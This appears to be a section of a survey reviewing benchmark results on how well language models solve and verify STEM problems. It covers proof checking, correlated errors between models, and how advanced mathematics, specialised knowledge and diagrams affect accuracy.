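| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.0% | 73.0% |
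| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

A model may reject some correct work because it can't solve the problem itself. On problems that the models had solved, Gemini 4 Argon still rejected correct work least often (1.6%) and GLM-5.3-Flash most often (50.0%). Pooled over these problems, the rate was 12.4% for the ten proprietary models and 34.6% for the three open-weight models.

Five models accepted correct solutions more often than they solved the problems themselves. GPT-5.6 Luna solved fewer than two thirds of the problems, but it accepted 76.0% of the correct solutions under pressure and caught 91.4% of the sign errors. It is evidently better at following a clear solution than at producing one.

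The best models' results are convincing for these two kinds of error. Gemini 4 Argon found nearly all the errors and accepted nearly all the correct work, even though the question biased it towards rejection. The weaker models' results are harder to interpret without a neutral question about correct work.

The positions of the errors were also predictable. The sign error was always in step 1, and the swapped labels were in step 2 in 49 of 52 cases. A model that always answered "wrong, step 1" would have scored 100% on the sign errors. Running all 13 models through the benchmark once cost about $2,000, so each model attempted each task only once, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

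### Textbook problems and original ones

Of the 200 problems, 98 come from six textbooks, and the researchers wrote the other 102. If models had memorised textbook solutions, they should do worse on the new problems. Ten of the thirteen did, but the median gap was only 1.8 points. The largest was 9.0 points, for GLM-5.3-Flash. With about 100 problems in each group, the standard error of such a gap is about 6 points, so even the largest could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 scored 5.3 points higher on the new problems.

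The two groups also contain different mixes of problems. By the researchers' count, 45 of the original problems ask either for the bars that carry no force or for an unknown load or dimension, compared with 12 of the textbook problems. Models may find these kinds of problems harder or easier regardless of their source. Comparing original and textbook problems separately for each kind would remove this difference, but some of the groups would be very small.

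The gaps were larger under pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted correct solutions to textbook problems 19.1 points more often than correct solutions to original ones, a difference of more than three standard errors. The gap was about 15 points for the three models with public weights. Apostolakis and colleagues suggest that models may defend familiar solutions more firmly, although they did not test which problems the models had seen in training. If so, students whose instructors write their own problems would get the least reliable support.

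### Planted errors and real ones

Real student work skips steps, mixes notations and may contain several mistakes at once, so Apostolakis and colleagues regard their detection rates as an upper limit. Studies in other fields support this view.

The most direct comparison comes from *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tests a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. For kinds of error that a language model had to judge, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced on its own. Even that figure overstates how well the system detects errors, because it also withheld between a third and two fifths of the correct answers before the researchers planted errors in them.

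*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found the same pattern in reviews of scientific papers, where every system did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), the models' marks also matched the correct marks better on a synthetic set of proofs than on a human set.

Planted errors are not always easy to find, though. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to plant errors in scientific papers, and the best checker found at most 39.1% of them, even with ten guesses per paper. Errors planted by GPT-5 were generally harder to find than those planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reversed sign in a truss calculation is relatively easy to find. The false rule in the block-and-puck solution would probably be harder to spot because it sounds like real physics.

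### Proving and verifying in AdvancedMathBench

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real errors made by other models. One part, ProverBench, has 200 undergraduate and 45 doctoral-level problems that require a proof. The other, VerifierBench, has 888 proofs written by models. The checker is given a problem and a proof, and must decide whether the proof is valid and explain why.

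Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics judged every proof in full and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. Many benchmarks mark only the first error, but in a long proof that may be a slip in notation, with the fatal error coming later.

The table shows six of the eleven models. GPT-5.5 ran at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Doctoral problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
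|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 48.9% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 40.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 40.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 17.8% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5% | 28.9% | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 2.2% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

A language model produced the last column by comparing each explanation with the experts' analysis, and its judgments agreed with those of human assessors 96.7% of the time. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections were based on a wrong or incomplete reason. A student who received such a reply would know that the solution contained an error but might look for it in the wrong place.

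Every model was better at accepting valid proofs than at rejecting invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 proved more than GLM-5.2 at both levels but accepted 62% of the invalid proofs, compared with 33% for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 was stricter and rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for something harmless, such as omitting a step that mathematicians usually leave out.

These numbers don't show whether proving or verifying is the weaker skill, because the two are scored on different scales. Kong and colleagues rank checkers by the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for valid proofs and the rejection rate for invalid ones. When the checker's reason also counted, the best result was 65.1, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is close to GPT-5.5's 64.5 for proving undergraduate problems. However, random guessing would get half of a checker's verdicts right if reasons were ignored, and it would never produce a proof.

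On 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both parts, the models that proved more were also better at rejecting invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.784. Overall verification scores correlated only weakly with proving scores (0.214), because some good provers were too strict and some weaker ones accepted almost everything. With eleven models, any correlation below about 0.6 could easily be chance. The evidence therefore supports a link between proving and finding flaws, but is too limited to show much about how proving relates to the rest of verification.

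Kong and colleagues argue that a model that avoids an error in its own proofs may still miss it in someone else's. Most of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs took a wrong approach, while most of the invalid proofs it accepted contained faulty reasoning or gaps. But faulty reasoning and gaps may just have been the most common errors in the proofs it had to check. Knowing what share of each kind of error it missed would settle the matter.

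The team had a smaller model judge each candidate proof several times and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. The 888 proofs are therefore unusually hard to judge, and the tested models would probably reject a larger share of invalid proofs in ordinary use.

The proving scores are also imperfect because an automatic verifier produced them. On 94 test proofs not used in its training, the verifier accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. At these rates, a flawless prover would score 79%, and a model whose proofs were all wrong would score 15%. But gpt-oss-120b scored only 2.2% on the doctoral problems, so the verifier must be more reliable on ordinary proofs than on the 94 hard ones. How much more reliable it is for the leading models is unknown.

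### Repeating a check with the same model

Kong and colleagues' verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable. A single reading accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of the invalid ones. If the readings were independent, eight of them would reject nearly every invalid proof but accept only

$$0.814^8=19\%$$

of the valid ones. The actual figures were 85.0% and 79.4%, not far from those for a single reading. The verifier mostly makes the same mistakes each time, so repetition costs little but also adds little.

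Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities that nobody could look up exactly. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Asking a second model therefore adds more information than asking the same model again, although the two models' errors are still far from independent.

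Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. They measured a checker's usefulness by imagining a solver that keeps trying until the checker accepts a solution. The gain is the share of accepted solutions that would be correct, minus the solver's original accuracy.

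For example, suppose that a solver is right 60% of the time, and that a checker accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. Of the accepted solutions,

$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.3}=82\%$$

are correct, a gain of 22 points. If the checker accepts 60% of the wrong solutions instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

Models gained least when they checked their own solutions and most when a model from a different family checked them. A model accepted more of another model's wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more alike. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. One reason may be that some of them already check their work as they go, so the errors that remain are ones they have already overlooked. Qwen3 models, for example, used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions.

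On μ-MATH, by contrast, GPT-4o accepted its own wrong solutions about as often as it accepted wrong solutions from most other models. The two findings are compatible because μ-MATH gives the checker the correct answer. Without that answer, a checker has to rely on its own reasoning, and a misconception that produced the wrong solution can also make that solution look right.

### When a second model finds more

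*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested model reviews of 30 programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude in a fresh session, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. None was told where the errors were.

Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two different models. On the 29 pieces where a comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

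The results also varied with the kind of work. On tutorials, all six set-ups with a second model did better than all four with Claude when Song counted both missed errors and false alarms. On programs, Claude did best. A weak second model did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20.0% of the errors per review when it also saw the original request, compared with 27.1% for Claude in a fresh session.

Song's program counted 1,995 false alarms (findings that matched no planted error) in the second models' reviews, almost four per review. In an average review, 28% to 29% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, compared with 31.5% of Claude's. About one in fifteen false alarms were claims that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because the reviewer's training data didn't include it. Some of the others may identify real mistakes that Claude had made unprompted, since the program checks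 findings only against planted errors.

The comparison may also have missed some of Claude's correct findings, because the matching program looked partly for Korean keywords and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the round behind the main result were in English. Claude's results also varied widely across its three rounds, in which it found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Still, mixed pairs found more errors whichever rounds were paired, with 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors compared with 30.0% to 42.7% for pairs of Claude reviews.

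### Shared and unshared errors

A second model can help only where it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats every time. They asked each trivia or science question 16 times and counted an error as consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error.

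This figure suggests that another model will often disagree with a stable mistake, but it underestimates how many mistakes the two models share because it leaves out questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time. It also covers only answers that Llama produced itself, and a model that would have answered correctly may still approve a persuasive wrong solution.

Song's experiment does test whether a second model notices someone else's errors, and there the overlap was larger than chance. In the first round, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If each error had been equally easy to find and the two had worked independently, they would have had about

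$$\frac{56\times64}{150}\approx 24$$

in common. They had 35 in common, and both missed 65. Some errors are harder than others for any reviewer, which could explain the overlap without any shared misconception.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports less hopeful results than Tan and colleagues do. If two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. According to Song's summary of the study, the models did so about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did models from the same developer.

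The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% figure also includes questions that the second model got right. If the second model fails 40 of every 100 questions that the first one fails, and chooses the same wrong option on 60% of those 40, it repeats 24 of the 100 errors. Multiple choice also makes agreement more likely because each question has only three wrong answers.

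The choice of models also matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) took pairs of answers to difficult science questions where at least one answer was wrong, and measured how often both were the same wrong answer. Across four pairs of models, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

Using a larger model as the checker may help more than using one from a different model family. Tan and colleagues trained a small program to detect Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors from that model's internal activity and the internal activity of a second model reading the same answer. The table shows how often the program rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one. Without a second model, it did so 82.5% of the time.

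| Second model | Same family (Qwen) | Different family (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Small (3 billion parameters) | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| Large (70 or 72 billion parameters) | 86.9% | 87.9% |

Using a model from a different family added about 1 point, and using a larger model added more than 3. This fits Song's result, in which the reviewer's ability may have mattered more than its independence, although one experiment used a model's internal activity and the other used a model's written reviews.

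Physics and chemistry seem especially prone to shared errors because so many problems depend on conventions. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, but to none of 530 mathematics problems. Four of the six were genuine shared errors, each from a common convention or assumption. In one, all four models gave an enthalpy per mole where the question required something else. The AtmosCoder-Bench problem on the Earth's rotation looks like another example, since more than half of the attempts gave exactly half the correct value.

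## How advanced mathematics, specialised knowledge and diagrams affect results

Models usually score lower on advanced coursework than on elementary coursework, but the cause is hard to identify because advanced problems tend to differ from elementary ones in several ways at once. A third-year electromagnetism problem may need vector calculus, a formula that few people outside physics know and a drawing of the apparatus, and it may also take fifteen steps instead of five. A model that gets it wrong may have failed at any of these, or may have made an unrelated arithmetic error.

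Suppose that a benchmark has 100 elementary problems, 20 of them with diagrams, and 100 advanced ones, 80 of them with diagrams. A model solves 90% of the problems without a diagram and 50% of those with one, regardless of level. Its scores on the elementary and advanced problems are

$$0.8\times90+0.2\times50=82\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.2\times90+0.8\times50=58\%.$$

Anyone who saw only these scores would conclude that advanced material costs the model 24 points, when it costs nothing.

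### Ways to separate the causes

The most direct method is to compare results on a matched pair, two versions of a problem that differ in one respect. For the block and the puck, one version could show the set-up in a drawing and the other could describe it in words. If a solver succeeds only with the description, it has trouble reading the drawing.

Researchers can test for missing knowledge by supplying it. If a model solves a problem about a block and a puck only after being told that objects in an elastic collision separate as fast as they approached each other, it either didn't know this rule or didn't think to use it. The result doesn't show which, because the hint also reveals that the rule is relevant.

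When the problems are already fixed, researchers can use a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1M+\beta_2K+\beta_3D+\beta_4n,$$

where $M$, $K$ and $D$ are 1 if the problem requires advanced mathematics, specialised knowledge or a diagram, and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of steps. This works only if enough problems have one feature without the others. In the example above, the 20 elementary problems with diagrams and the 20 advanced ones without make it possible. If every advanced problem had a diagram and no elementary one did, no calculation could separate the two effects.

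Most published results are plain comparisons between categories, so they need careful reading.

### Calculus before and after reasoning models

The table gives U-MATH results that Chernyshev and colleagues obtained in early 2025. Each subject has 150 text-only problems.

| Subject | Questions per problem | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1.93 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
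| Precalculus | 1.51 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Multivariable calculus | 1.74 | 49.3% | 69.3% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| Sequences and series | 1.36 | 46.7% | 72.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Differential calculus | 2.37 | 30.0% | 49.3% | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Integral calculus | 1.09 | 27.3% | 38.7% | 87.3% | 90.7% |

The gap between scores on algebra and integral calculus problems shrank from 63 percentage points with GPT-4o to 7 with a version of o1 only four months newer. GPT-4o solved 90.0% of the algebra problems and 27.3% of the integral calculus problems, which on its own looks like a clear effect of advanced mathematics, while o1 solved 97.3% and 90.7%.

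Comparing two DeepSeek models helps explain this improvement. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, so they probably started with much the same knowledge of calculus, but it trained R1 to reason at length. R1 scored more than twice as high as V3 in integral calculus. Part of the difference may come from the test. Chernyshev and colleagues let reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens but limited the others to 4,096, so V3 may have run out of room on some problems it could have solved.

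The scores don't follow the order in which students take the courses. Multivariable calculus builds on differential calculus, but all four models scored higher on the multivariable problems. One reason may be that the differential calculus problems have more questions, and a model gets credit for a problem only if it answers every question correctly. If success on each question is independent of the others, a score of $s$ on problems with $q$ questions implies a success rate of about $s^{1/q}$ per question. For GPT-4o, this rate is 60% in differential calculus and 30% in integral calculus, although its scores in the two subjects are nearly the same.

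### Definite integrals

Much harder integrals exist than those in a first calculus course. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGRALBENCH*, collected 317 of them from a handbook of special functions and three series of integration competitions. One example is

$$\int_0^1\frac{\ln\left(2x+\sqrt{1+4x^2}\right)\arccos x}{\sqrt{1+4x^2}}\,dx=-\frac{\pi}{16}\,\mathrm{Li}_2(-4)\approx0.4653,$$

where $\mathrm{Li}_2$ is the dilogarithm, a function that few undergraduates meet.

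Nine models attempted every integral three times in mid-2025. The best, Qwen3-235B, found a correct formula at least once for 56.15% of the integrals, and all three times for 38.17%. Experts had rated each integral's difficulty from 1 to 5. The models solved nearly all the integrals at the two lowest levels and often almost none at the two highest.

This is fairly strong evidence that harder mathematics itself causes failures, because the problems involve no diagrams or physics. But harder integrals also tend to take longer to solve, and some require knowing a particular identity.

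The models also had to give each answer as a number, to within a millionth. GPT-4.1 found the correct formula at least once for 47.00% of the integrals, but the correct number for only 26.81%. So for at least a fifth of the integrals, it apparently did the integration correctly but never got the number right. These figures are somewhat uncertain because Tang and colleagues describe the check on formulas as a comparison with the model's own number. Under that rule, a wrong formula would pass if the model gave a matching wrong number.

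Some failures had little to do with integration. Models ran out of space, repeated the same line endlessly or put the answer in the wrong format. One model gave the correct answer, $\sqrt\pi$, as the decimal 1.7724538509 but wrongly stated that no simple closed form existed.

### Quantum field theory in October 2026

Problems in quantum field theory should show whether advanced mathematics is still the main obstacle for language models. The 75 problems that Liu and colleagues wrote require long derivations, and 33 of them concern supersymmetry and conformal field theory, which universities often teach in separate courses after the standard one. Twelve of the 39 models tested scored above 95%. The table shows how OpenAI's models did on these 33 problems and on the other 42.

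| Model | Released | Supersymmetry and conformal field theory (33) | Other topics (42) | All (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 54.5% | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 72.7% | 71.4% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 97.0% | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 81.8% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 100% | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

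From GPT-4.1 on, no model did worse on the more specialised topics than on the others. GPT-5.2's score may have dropped because the researchers left most of its settings at their defaults. A model with a true success rate of about 95% could still get a perfect score on 75 problems, so the benchmark can no longer rank the leading models.

Renormalisation, the technique for removing infinities from calculations, is part of any standard course, but the best models struggled with it most. The twelve models that scored above 95% had 20 failures in total. Nine of these, each by a different model, were in renormalisation, which has only six problems. If all nine models failed the same problem, it may be unusually hard, or its answer key may be wrong or depend on an unusual convention.

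Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 sort all the failures by cause. Conceptual errors made up 47.2% of the failures in the weaker half of the models and 23.4% in the stronger half. The weaker models failed about a third of the time and the stronger models about 5% of the time, so conceptual errors spoiled about 15% of the weaker models' answers but only about 1% of the stronger models'. Calculation errors spoiled about 6% of the weaker models' answers and about 1% of the stronger models'.

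In another 23.4% of the stronger models' failures, familiar knowledge interfered with the solution. One problem required a conserved charge with a stated normalisation. Kimi K3 derived the correct formula but then multiplied it by a constant to match the form physicists usually use, which made its answer wrong.

A model can also recall the correct answer after its derivation has failed. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a quantity called the central charge of a theory with a parameter $\lambda$. Its working implied that the value is always 2, but it then mentioned "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and wrote the correct formula, which depends on $\lambda$. Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge, found that the working did not support 7.2% of correct answers, averaged over the models. This figure is rough, because the judge's verdicts on such cases matched physicists' verdicts only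 73% of the time in a sample of 60 responses.

### When the field's own knowledge is missing

The strongest evidence that the need for specialised knowledge causes failures comes from *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 520 mostly graduate-level problems in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. The best model, Grok 4, got 28.9% right.

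The benchmark also gives partial credit for a formula that resembles the key. A program represents both formulas as trees of symbols and operations, and counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. If this number divided by the size of the correct tree is $r$, the score is

$$100\text{ if }r=0,\qquad 60-100r\text{ if }0<r<0.6,\qquad 0\text{ otherwise}.$$

An answer with one extra term, in a tree of 13 parts, gets $60-100/13\approx52$ points. Grok 4 averaged 36.0 points, about 7 more than its accuracy. Wrong answers always earn less than 60 points, so at least 12% of its answers must have been wrong but similar in form to the correct answer. Such answers may contain only a small slip, but a missing term can also be a serious physics mistake.

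To find out why the models failed, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the errors in the wrong answers, with more than one label allowed. Its labels matched those of experts in 98% of 300 test cases. The table gives the number of labels for some of the models.

| Model | Wrong concept or physical model | Mathematics or logic | Broken or unfinished output | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 305 | 114 | 4 | 18 |
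| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 215 | 132 | 4 | 47 |
| o3 | 191 | 151 | 0 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 257 | 150 | 0 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 131 | 104 | 184 | 27 |

Across all 17 models in this analysis, 58% of the error labels were for wrong concepts and 26% for mathematics or logic, so the models had more trouble with physics than with mathematics. The stronger models made fewer conceptual errors but often more mathematical ones, perhaps because a solver has to choose the right method before it can make a mistake in carrying it out.

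Reasoning models did no better than others. With thinking switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's partial-credit score fell from 24.1 to 20.6, although it made only about half as many conceptual errors. Most of the new failures were broken or unfinished responses. This points to a simpler explanation than the one Wang and colleagues suggest, which is that longer reasoning gives errors more chances to spread.

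Results by topic give mixed evidence that models struggle with specialised knowledge. o3 averaged 46.4 points on a group of general topics such as quantum mechanics, but 23.7 on magnetism and 27.8 on semiconductors. Grok 4, however, did almost as well on superconductivity (43.4) as on the general topics (45.8).

Condensed matter physics no longer seems so difficult for newer models. In 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.2% on the research-level problems in Ansari and colleagues' repaired version of CMT-Benchmark. Faulty problems like those they repaired could also have lowered the scores on CMPhysBench, though experts had checked its solutions.

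### Queues, inventories and a doctoral exam

Stochastic modelling, the mathematics of systems affected by chance, can be used to compare abstract theory with its application. In one homework problem, a shop refills its stock to a level $S$ whenever the stock falls to $s$ or below, and the solver has to find the long-run fraction of time that the stock is at or above a given level. For *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems*, Kumar, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 175 graduate homework problems and removed 104 that were too well known to be a useful test.

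GPT-4o marked the solutions out of 100. The table gives average marks, published in September 2025.

| Model | Probability theory (37) | Stochastic processes (23) | Stochastic modelling (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.0 | 96.3 | 92.6 |
| o1 | 95.5 | 95.3 | 90.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.7 | 87.0 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3 | 73.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.4 | 76.0 | 58.2 |

Probability theory is the most abstract of the three subjects, but every model did best on it and worst on modelling, which applies the theory to queues and stocks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the modelling problems are harder because they are more open-ended. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there are only eleven modelling problems, although the order is the same for all six models.

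The researchers also marked three models' answers to eight modelling problems from past doctoral qualifying exams at Columbia Business School. o3-mini averaged 95.8, o1 94.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84.6, with a pass mark of 60. The models nearly always had the right idea and lost marks mostly for missing calculations or steps in a proof. Knowledge of the field was therefore not the main weakness on these problems, though eight is a small sample.

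A model could analyse a problem correctly and still write a faulty program. When Kumar and colleagues asked o1 for code to manage stock from a cheap, slow supplier and an expensive, fast one, its program mishandled the arrival of orders and produced absurd costs.

### What experts found in wrong engineering answers

In 2026, Gull and colleagues had three engineers classify each of 137 wrong answers to EngTrace problems. The engineers chose the first category that applied from a list that began with invented facts, continued with errors such as a wrong set-up or formula, and ended with calculation errors. They agreed closely, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

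Calculation slips caused most of the errors by Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B. They were also the largest category for gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of the four, though it made more conceptual errors than the others. This result is more convincing because an answer with both a conceptual error and a slip counted as conceptual. However, the engineers read responses produced at the models' default settings, and switching GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B to medium reasoning effort removed many of their errors. The remaining errors may have a different mix of causes.

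In EngTrace, conceptual errors were rarer on easy problems than on intermediate and advanced ones. This suggests that advanced content causes some failures, but it doesn't show which part of the content is responsible. The experts who rated the templates' difficulty considered the concepts, the mathematics and the number of connected steps together, so the difficulty levels don't separate the effects of each.

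To test knowledge more directly, the team gave three models the equations needed for 450 of the problems, where the template stated them. gpt-oss-20b's score rose by 6.8 points, partly because it ran out of space less often. For Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, any change was smaller than 5 points. This matches Ran and colleagues' finding that removing formulas from the problem statements hurts a small model far more than GPT-5.5. Not knowing the formulas seems to hurt mainly weak models.

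Offering Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini a Python interpreter, which should reduce calculation errors, changed their scores by less than 5 points. Claude Sonnet 5 had few errors left to remove. GPT-5.4 mini had more, so its result is harder to explain. The models could choose when to use the interpreter, and GPT-5.4 mini may not have used it where it was needed.

Of the 126 answers marked wrong for the five best models in the full evaluation, 38 were within 0.2% of the correct value but did not match the number of digits the question required.

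### Knowledge that small models fail to use

In early 2026, Li and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models on STEMVerse, which classifies problems by subject and the kind of thinking they require. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Qwen2.5-7B solved 54.3% of the mathematics problems labelled "apply" but only 34.0% of those labelled "analyse". Li and colleagues interpret this as a collapse in reasoning when a problem requires more than following a known procedure.

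The sources of the problems could also explain the drop. The mathematics set combines school-level word problems from GSM8K with problems from olympiads and other competitions. If the labeller put most of the GSM8K problems under "apply" and many of the competition problems under "analyse", the drop may only show that competition problems are harder. Comparing the two labels within each source would help to test this.

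Individual cases are better evidence of a gap between having knowledge and using it. One question was about how many ways a molecule of 60 atoms can vibrate. For a molecule of $N$ atoms that don't lie in a straight line, the number is $3N-6$, or 174 for $N=60$. The model correctly recalled that $N=60$ but failed to apply the formula, and justified its answer with a theory about heat in solids. On another question, Qwen3-14B correctly worked out which of four forces is the odd one out but then chose a different option, an error that supplying more facts would not have prevented.

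### Diagrams

In these results, o1 has the largest gap between text and images, on U-MATH. The table compares this gap with some later results. The CFE-Bench results come from Gao and colleagues, and the *Fundamentals of Physics* results come from Bralin and Rebello.

| Problems | Model | Results from | Text only | With images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-MATH | GPT-4o | early 2025 | 53.9% | 33.5% | 20.4 |
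| U-MATH | o1 | early 2025 | 93.1% | 58.5% | 34.6 |
| CFE-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 64.9% | 48.6% | 16.3 |
| CFE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 52.8% | 36.8% | 16.0 |
| CFE-Bench | Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 48.5% | 45.1% | 3.4 |
| *Fundamentals of Physics* | o4-mini | July 2026 | 96% | 79% | 17 |

None of these rows compares the same problems with and without a picture. In U-MATH, the two groups also have different mixes of subjects. Differential and integral calculus make up 64% of the problems with images but only a third of those without. If the text-only problems had the same mix of subjects as the visual ones, GPT-4o would have scored 43.8% on them instead of 53.9%, and the gap between its text-only and visual scores would shrink by about half. o1 would have scored 90.7% on the text-only problems, so its gap would still be 32 points.

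The choice of subjects therefore explains very little for o1. Chernyshev and colleagues looked through the visual problems and found no sign that the mathematics was harder. In differential calculus it may even be easier, since GPT-4o solved 37.1% of the problems with images and 30.0% of those without. That difference could be chance, but the much smaller Pixtral 12B had a larger gap, solving 30.0% with images and 10.7% without.

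o1's score with images may even flatter its ability to read them. o3-mini, which received no images, solved 69 of the 200 visual problems. If o1 solved the same 69, it solved only 48 of the other 131, or 37%.

Some models with vision were also weaker at mathematics in general. QwQ-32B solved 82.7% of U-MATH's text-only problems. The same company's QVQ-72B, a larger reasoning model that accepts images, solved 69.7%. A low score on visual problems may therefore partly reflect weaker mathematics.

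GPT-4o scored 46.78% on EEE-Bench in November 2024, or about 36% after correction for guessing, which shows that problems of this kind were difficult at the time. The model had to know electronics as well as read the circuit diagrams, and the benchmark has no text-only part, so the score doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the diagrams.

The gaps between text-only and image scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on CFE-Bench are about half the size of o1's on U-MATH. This does not establish that the effect of diagrams halved in a year. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed a third of the text-only problems, which leaves less room for a gap, and CFE-Bench's filter probably removed some of the easier image problems. The standard error of Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap is about 5 points.

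The physics textbook allows a fairer comparison because both groups of problems come from the same chapters and have a similar style. o4-mini's 17-point gap there is large, but the model dates from 2025, so the result isn't evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

In mechanics, recent models do very well on problems that depend on geometry. The best one solved 97.0% of TrussTutor-Bench's truss problems in October 2026. Measuring how much having to read a drawing lowers the score would require testing the same problems in another form, but misread drawings can explain at most the 3.0% of problems that the model failed.

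Gemini 2.5 Flash scored much higher on reading diagrams than on algebra in Wasiq and colleagues' stage-by-stage marks. This suggests that errors often come from the calculation, even in problems with diagrams. But a grader that misreads a diagram in the same way as the solver would give full marks for the misreading.

### Are advanced elements the main cause?

On text problems, the effect of advanced mathematics and specialised knowledge depends on the model. Most of the evidence up to mid-2025 suggests that both lower accuracy. Models did much worse on hard integrals than on easy ones, and more than half of their errors in condensed matter physics were conceptual. But reasoning models had already closed most of the gap between algebra and calculus on U-MATH.

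The evidence from 2026 mostly goes against the claim. All eleven models in EngTrace scored lower on advanced problems than on easy ones, but the gaps ranged from 0.6 to 18.1 points, and only the gap for gpt-oss-20b was clearly larger than chance would explain in the stricter test that Gull and colleagues used. Problem length separated strong models from weak ones more clearly than difficulty level did. On problems with at least six intermediate results, the top five models each scored zero on at most 6.1% of problems, while the bottom five scored zero on 10.4% to 25.4%.

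Gao and colleagues' step experiments are consistent with this, since Gemini 3 Flash could do most of the individual steps in problems it had failed. But the steps it failed may be the ones that need advanced mathematics or an unfamiliar formula.

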